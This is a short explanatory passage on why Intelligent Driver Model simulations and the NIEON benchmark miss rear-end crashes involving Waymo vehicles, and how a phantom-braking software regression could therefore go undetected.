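The clearest examples of what a standard IDM simulation misses are the 13 crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo car from behind. Drivers who followed the IDM would have reacted instantly and avoided almost all of them. They would also have avoided the 22 crashes expected at the human rate, so the simulation would have shown no difference between Waymo's vehicles and human drivers.

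That would also hide a change for the worse. Suppose a new version of the software makes the car brake sharply for shadows. On a real road, some drivers behind would be looking elsewhere and would hit the car. In the simulation, every IDM driver behind would stop in time, so the new version would look as safe as the old one. The test against NIEON would miss these crashes too, because it puts the attentive driver in the Waymo car's place, not in the car behind.
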